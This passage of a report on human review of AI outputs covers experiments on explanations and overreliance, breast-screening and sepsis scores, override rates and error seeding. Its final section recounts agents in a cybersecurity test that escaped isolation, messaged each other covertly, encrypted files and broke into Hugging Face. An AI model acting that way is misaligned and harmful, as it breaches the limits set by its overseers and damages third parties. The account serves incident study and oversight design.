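The AI's answer improved participants' accuracy without raising their confidence. The explanation did not improve accuracy but raised confidence by 0.2 points on the scale, a small increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants had also learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If that rate held for these puzzles, they would have done much better by accepting every answer.

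Participants had already considered the AI's answer once before they saw the explanation, and may have been reluctant to change their answers again. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 100 people in five groups, each of which saw one kind of display from the start. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Showing explanations or probabilities did not reliably improve results over showing the AI's answer alone.

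The group that saw the AI's probability for every option had the highest accuracy. When the AI was wrong, this group still found the right answer in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for the group given written explanations. With 20 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers then applied a rule to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and used the person's answer otherwise. It reached 69.5% accuracy. It resembles Dong's rule for flagging close calls, except that the person cannot overrule the AI when the gap is large. The researchers devised the rule after collecting the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

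Their third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, with 80 people and an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
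| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. This was the only group in the last two experiments to do clearly better than the AI alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one may be a copying mistake, but the gain in accuracy is large. Participants still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

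### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The results probably differ because readers can compare a written argument with the question in front of them, but may have to solve a visual puzzle again to check an explanation of it. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a correct answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking quick, but otherwise accepting the answer is easiest.

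The same contrast could arise in the benefits office. A caseworker who is given the explanation "Her savings exceed the limit" has to add up four bank accounts to check it. If the explanation is "Statement 2, page 3: balance 11,400", he knows where to look and may notice within seconds that the account is in the claimant's mother's name.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to sources raised the share of the AI assistant Theta's errors that participants caught from 21.8% to 31.8%. Participants also spent longer on those questions, 1.39 minutes instead of 0.89, but they clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so an assistant that invents sources could have a different effect. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the benefit, perhaps because people felt they had read enough.

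Participants were also less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves than when they were consistent. One response, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so the difference may partly be due to something else about those three questions. A developer who makes explanations consistent could remove a useful warning without improving the answers.

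Another approach is to give the reader arguments on both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each display. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the published results.

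| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

People judged the same share of answers correctly with the full trace as with the two-sided arguments, but they accepted more answers, both right and wrong, with the trace. An office that mainly wants to avoid wrong refusals would prefer the two-sided arguments. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, which doesn't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per display, gaps of a few points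 could easily be due to chance.

The summary is most relevant to the caseworker's situation because it is closest to what his screen shows. It changed people's judgments very little. Traces and summaries seemed most useful to people familiar with a problem, and the two-sided arguments to people who did not think they could solve it.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Review thresholds are based on the assumption that people do better than the AI on the cases sent to them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. The final comparison used 122 of the cases where the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of these right and people working alone got 28.4%, so handing all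 these cases to an unaided person would have made the results worse.

The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Fewer than 80 questions were in the second group, so the smaller gain could be chance, but a real benefit of that size or larger is also possible. People improved mainly by adopting correct answers rather than by catching the model's errors, as a reviewer must do.

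Participants who saw two suggested answers tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even if the second was right, though seeing two should have warned them that the first might be wrong. Suggestions helped when they shortened the work, such as by giving people one hypothesis to check against a long text. On tedious questions, participants used the suggestion as a shortcut.

Choosing better between the person's answer and the model's might help more than a better display. When Xu and colleagues used calibrated confidence to make this choice, accuracy across 952 test questions rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence was a poor guide to which ones. In the deception tasks, confidence scores ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance.

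Caseworkers at a benefits office should be in a better position than Xu and colleagues' participants, because they know the rules and can telephone the applicant. The participants were laypeople, and some of the questions would be difficult even for specialists. Still, before sending every case below 0.80 to a caseworker, the office could measure how often caseworkers are right on those cases when they decide alone.

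### Deciding before seeing the answer

One way to keep an AI's answer from influencing people too much is to hide it until they have made their own decision. In 2021 Buçinca and co-authors tested this and other interruptions, which they called cognitive forcing. The interruptions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but the designs that reduced it most were also the ones participants liked least. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect, along with asking for a second opinion. They found no clear effect for feature attributions or for showing the AI's uncertainty, which are similar to two items on the caseworker's screen. Their list is a rough guide because it is based on only a few studies of each measure.

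In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and each extra point of confidence in that first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. This suggests that confident caseworkers who decide first would be less likely to accept the AI's errors when they are right, but also less likely to accept its corrections when they are wrong. An office therefore has to measure both how often caseworkers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice before concluding that deciding first helps.

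In most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. The studies usually did this to measure reliance and had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so they provide little evidence on whether deciding first helps. They may also overstate how independent people would be in an office, where the recommendation is on the screen when the file opens.

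Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation also takes up the time that the AI was meant to save. The benefits office could require this for only a random tenth of refusals, or have reviewers record just one finding, such as the applicant's total savings, before they see the recommendation. It could test either version by randomly assigning old files to show the recommendation before or after the reviewer's entry, then comparing the mistakes and the time spent.

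### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's output may depend on dozens of actions, so reviewers often get a list of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants. Magentic-UI is an agent that uses a web browser and shows a description and screenshots of what it did.

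In the first experiment, employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participants working with the agent failed to add a pizza to an online basket in one of nine attempts, to list tuna recipes in five of ten, and to compare aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded adding three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The participant could have found the error by checking the basket, much as a reviewer can find errors in a log by comparing it with an independent record.

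The second study compared three shorter displays. Reviewers found the most errors with a display that listed the task's requirements and how the agent had met them, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy while hiding mistakes in individual steps.

The third study tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between people. With the new interface, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85). These figures are rough because only 12 people took part, but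 measuring review time alone would have made the interface look successful.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) raises a similar concern about programming. In the experiment, 36 people supervised an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong without causing an error message. They were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The researchers also recorded where participants looked and their bodily reactions, which could help distinguish reviewers who never looked at the evidence from those who misunderstood it.

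*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that people should take part while the agent works instead of reviewing its work afterwards. Its agent writes each decision into spreadsheet cells, where the user can inspect and change it before the next step. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people detected errors that the researchers say a later review would have missed. This approach suits a user who has asked for one spreadsheet, but a caseworker with 40 files a day could not follow every step.

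In experiments on judging an agent's work, these step lists are the closest thing to a log that reviewers have been given. None of these experiments gave people a tamper-evident log together with a second record of the same events. Dai and colleagues did show volunteers logs, but asked whether someone had altered the logs, not whether the agent's work was right. A useful next test would be to give appeal officers the same disputed decisions with and without a tamper-evident log and count how many they resolve correctly.

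None of these experiments gave reviewers a reading of a model's internal activity either. Xu and colleagues propose using probes in the future to find cases where a model is confidently wrong. In AuditBench, the investigator that used such readings was a language model.

### From crowd workers to caseworkers

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used laypeople or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, and that seven used a simulated AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes controlled studies for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Li and Steyvers' experiment took a median of nine minutes and paid participants one cent for each correct judgment. A caseworker has more reason to be careful than these participants, because a mistake can make someone lose their home, but may also be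 tired by the thirtieth file of the day.

Short experiments can show that a display can change behaviour, because random assignment rules out most other explanations, but they are poor at predicting how many errors a particular office will catch. Professionals know more than typical participants, have access to other evidence and answer for their decisions. They also see error rates far below the 40% or 50% in a typical experiment, and a caseworker may look less carefully after 200 correct recommendations in a row.

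Professional knowledge does not remove the problem. In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and co-authors gave hospital clinicians written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with an AI's diagnoses. When the researchers deliberately biased the AI, the clinicians became less accurate. Explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. A later study by Rezaeian and colleagues also involved clinicians, but it is not a replication because it was much smaller and did not deliberately bias the AI.

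An office has to test its own staff to know how they would react, and the test needs more cases than one might expect. Suppose 20 caseworkers each review 40 old files, eight of which have a wrong recommendation, and see yellow highlights on half of the wrong recommendations and half of the correct ones. That gives 80 wrong recommendations with highlights and 80 without. If the caseworkers caught 65% of the errors with highlights and 50% without, the difference would be close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. The evidence would be weaker still if a few careful caseworkers had caught most of the errors.

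## Scores and explanations in routine use

In experiments with reviewers, researchers know which of the AI's outputs are wrong. An office using AI in routine work rarely knows this, so it can count how often its caseworkers disagree with the system but not how often they are right to disagree. Breast screening, a child-welfare hotline and hospital sepsis alerts provide better evidence, because researchers could later check the scores against another record.

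### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI-supported procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

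1. A commercial program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program can also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.
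4. The program flags the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist always makes the final decision. In the table below, interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
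|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and show 29% more cancers found with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, after all the women had been followed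 for two years.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows why so few second readings were enough.

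| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they accounted for 85% of the cancers found. This is strong evidence that the score is useful for allocating radiologists' time. The table probably makes the score look slightly better than it is, because two people examined the mammograms with a score of 10, and both knew the risk was high.

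The score is much less informative about any one mammogram. About 13 of every 14 women with a score of 10 had no cancer that the radiologists could find. A low score does not rule out cancer either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had a single reader.

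*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers from a three-dimensional form of mammography. Nineteen had AI scores of 1 to 7. In 12 of these, radiologists who knew that cancer had followed still judged the earlier images truly negative, so a second reader would not necessarily have found those cancers.

MASAI's design also doesn't separate the effect of the routing rule from the effects of showing radiologists the score and the marks. Lång and colleagues showed the score hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they expected no cancer and miss fewer cancers when they expected one. They argue that the unchanged rate of false alarms counts against harmful automation bias, but that rate only covers unnecessary recalls. A radiologist who relaxes after seeing a low score would miss cancers instead, and the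 overall interval-cancer rate might not rise if readers also caught more cancers at high scores. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the program on the mammograms from the double-reading group to compare radiologists with and without AI at the same level of risk.

The 16 radiologists all worked at one unit, and most were experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely on the AI more as they come to regard it as safe.

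### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software estimates how likely each child is to end up in care outside the home and how likely somebody is to report the child again, then displays the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for care outside the home is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

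For a time, faulty database queries replaced some facts about the families with zeros in the calculation. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have created such errors on purpose, but in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied these by recalculating the scores and comparing them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

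Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. If staff had simply followed the display, the two shares would have been about the same. When the correct label was "mandatory", they investigated about the same share of cases regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

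The evidence that staff corrected for errors is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected for overestimates.

After the tool arrived, staff still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory. These staff therefore used the score without always deferring to it, which counts against the view that reviewers inevitably defer.

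The staff also knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct because the fault affected only the queries. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but couldn't test each factor separately. Staff who join later and have always had the score might behave differently.

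The staff may not have noticed that particular scores were wrong. Someone deciding mainly from the records will tend to agree with the correct score, because the software calculates it from the same records. Their decisions could therefore have compensated for the fault without exposing it.

The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. The benefits office faces the same trade-off in deciding whether its screen should list the inputs.

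The "correct" score is itself a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. The investigations provide a partial check. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers provided services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. There is no comparable result for the families that staff did not investigate.

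### Sepsis alerts and how to count them

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software, offers hospitals a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis prediction model's first version, released in 2018. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent tests then found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by picking out patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

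Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

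| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold per case of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

On this measure, the independent results were about as good as the developer's or better. The first version, tested on the same visits, had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold. Michigan already misses 40% of cases with a threshold of 14, and it would miss more with Emory's 37. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were true than Oregon's, because sepsis was rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

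The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. These patients met sepsis criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that period.

An evaluation that counts each visit once can make the alerts look better than they seem to the staff who receive them. Tuttle and colleagues ran an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without showing anyone the alerts, and analysed the same stays in two ways.

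| | One score per stay | Repeated predictions during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The analysis with one score per stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it left out false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Tuning may explain some of the difference from the results of Wong and colleagues, whose AUROCs for individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours were between 0.75 and 0.85.

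Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC for individual predictions dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore count the cases it misses as well as the alerts it avoids.

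In response to a critical review of sepsis models, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget reporter Vaidya that most of the reviewed studies covered first-generation models, and pointed to the validation at four health systems. That is a fair defence of the second version, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

### What an override rate can show

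An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject. Offices can calculate it easily from their logs, and may be tempted to treat it as a measure of oversight. But it depends on both the system and the reviewer. If a share $e$ of recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones, the override rate is

$$O = e\,h + (1-e)\,f$$

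Three invented caseworkers each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20 of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker system, hurried reviewer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Weaker system, reviewer who rejects at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

All three have an override rate of 2%. A manager who sees only this figure can't tell whether 0 or 98 errors went out.

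High rejection rates are just as ambiguous. At Tufts, a doctor with perfect judgement would have dismissed the alarm for about six in seven flagged patients. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists chose not to recall 301 of the 490 women whom the program had flagged as extra high risk, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the 189 they did recall, 136 had cancer. The 61% rejection rate could reflect good judgement, depending on how many of the 301 later turned out to have cancer.

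Changes in the rate can still be a useful warning. The MASAI team monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial because a fall below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1% might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. A benefits office could investigate if overrides halved in a month. If it assigned files at random, it could also compare caseworkers, since they would see roughly the same share of wrong recommendations. A caseworker who overrides far less often than the others may be careless or may make fewer unnecessary changes, so someone would need to recheck a sample of that caseworker's files.

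### Planting known errors in the queue

The fault in Allegheny County was informative because researchers could later work out which scores had been wrong. An office can do something similar more safely by seeding, which means adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. Airports do this in X-ray screening, where software adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

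The benefits office could seed its queue in four steps.

1. Choose closed files for which two experienced caseworkers have independently agreed on the right decision.
2. Give some of them a wrong recommendation, with a score and written reason that look normal, and leave others with a correct one.
3. Change names and dates, mix the files into the queue, and block the software from sending any letter or payment.
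4. Count how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers reject, and how many correct ones.

The results give direct estimates of $h$ and $f$. With the ordinary override rate, they also give an estimate of how often the system is wrong in live cases:

$$e = \frac{O-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose caseworkers override 3% of live recommendations. They reject 24 of 60 seeded errors, so $h$ is 40%. They also reject 1% of the correct recommendations, so $f$ is 1%. The estimate of $e$ is then (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.40 − 0.01), or about 5%. Of every 1,000 live recommendations, about 51 would be wrong, and the caseworkers would catch about 20 of those. With only 60 seeded errors, $h$ could plausibly be from 29% to 53%, which puts the system's error rate between about 4% and 7%. The estimate of $f$ adds to this uncertainty.

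This calculation works only if seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the reviewer's ability. If the office seeded only glaring mistakes, such as refusing an applicant with no savings for having too much, it would overestimate its caseworkers' ability to catch errors. Errors found on appeal are more realistic, but they leave out the ones nobody noticed. Randomly rechecking finished cases would find some of those and provide a separate estimate of $e$.

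Seeding errors may matter even more for language models, which can give a persuasive reason for a wrong recommendation. None of the three systems in this section writes text. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI assistance for clinicians, distinguishes tasks in which a system flags findings in images from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician diagnoses from unstructured information. A caseworker's task of weighing a letter, a bank statement and a written reason is closer to open-ended reasoning, so MASAI's good results may not carry over to his work. The office could seed several kinds of error, including a wrong sum, a reason that attributes the mother's savings to the applicant, and a reason that omits a medical certificate, and report the catch rate for each.

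Seeded files take up time that caseworkers could spend on real applicants. Caseworkers who know that some files are tests may also read every file more carefully. This is a benefit if the office seeds the queue all year, but if it does so for only one month, the catch rate that month will probably be higher than in the other eleven.

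## What logs showed when incidents were investigated

Incidents test logs differently from seeded files, because nobody chose the failure in advance and investigators have only what the system recorded. Useful questions about each incident include what the system recorded, who held the record, when somebody read it, and what investigators could and couldn't establish from it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is unusually well documented because the victim, the developer and an outside team all published accounts.

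### One attack and three sets of records

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks were probably impossible. The company intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

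Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. The investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Record | Who held it | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs, matched with the agents' logs on an outside sandbox | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July | Which company's model was responsible |
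| Message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages exchanged through other channels |
| Transcripts with the full reasoning | OpenAI | What about 1,300 agents did and wrote | Exact times, and some lost stretches of activity |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it did not know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), sorts the agents'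 actions into about 6,280 groups. The agents had encrypted some of their material, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to decipher most of it.

OpenAI's transcripts already described the attack, but the two companies found the connection only by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. While investigating, it had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that no longer worked.

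### From recording to reading

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several signs that reached its staff.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions only that an internal team observed this |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
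| 5 July | An alert after an outage, then an unauthorised user account | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the ExploitGym tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Responders therefore knew about a message board two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of messages between agents in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

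OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it made this claim, so an unfamiliar incident would be a fairer test. The alert on 27 June also reached people, and they let the run continue. A new rule addresses that failure more directly, as OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

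After the attack, OpenAI searched the stored reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that agents had used improvised channels during training too, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common over one training run. It also found that agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. The evidence had existed for weeks or months, but nobody had searched it for this behaviour until they learned from the incident what to look for.

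Two other incidents had longer delays. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests going back to April. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

Some record must have survived in both cases, because the companies were able to date the events. The dates do not show how complete those records were or what prompted anyone to read them. Anthropic's disclosure came soon after OpenAI's, and OpenAI was reviewing old runs in the summer when it learned of the Medicare case. It is reasonable to suspect a connection in each case, but the timing does not prove one. OpenAI already knew about the event during the wait between August and 10 September, so better logging would not have led it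 to tell the government any sooner.

When logs are read late, the evidence may also be deleted before anyone sees it. If the benefits office deleted its logs after 60 days, it would lose an entry from 18 June on 17 August. An office that expects appeals after four months needs to keep its logs for more than four months. It should probably measure how long entries go unread as well as the share of events it records.

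### How outsiders checked what they had received

Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for the transcripts and the message board. On their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then, on request, about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. It also gave them a full copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

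The investigators offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader records and publishing sooner with a clear warning about gaps. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting the records would take substantial time. On their next visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

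The collection assembled to show the attack therefore left out most of it. In mid-August, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A text search for the board's name had selected these transcripts, so the selection no longer depended on anyone's judgment of which steps mattered. The investigators drew another 100 messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
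|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely source, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators conclude that agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, though the sample alone is compatible with a figure as low as about 95%. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the transcripts record a little over 90% of the activity.

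Dai and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find planted omissions, but in this incident nobody knew the answer beforehand. The comparison worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. However, OpenAI held both records, and the search and the test both began with the board, so they would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Matching the transcripts against Hugging Face's record of 17,600 actions, which OpenAI had not selected, could reveal such an agent.

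### Missing hours and false results

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to show the attack growing over a morning, but they may not establish which of two agents had an idea first.

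The agents' working environments occasionally reset, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Two of the 100 messages in the final test were missing from the transcript for this reason, but they were still on the board. The agent that wrote them later noted in its reasoning that it had no memory of sending them.

The transcripts also do not explain why many of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July. None of the eleven main coordinators of the attack continued beyond that morning. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which. An agent's transcript would not necessarily contain the reason, because the decision to stop it may have come from elsewhere.

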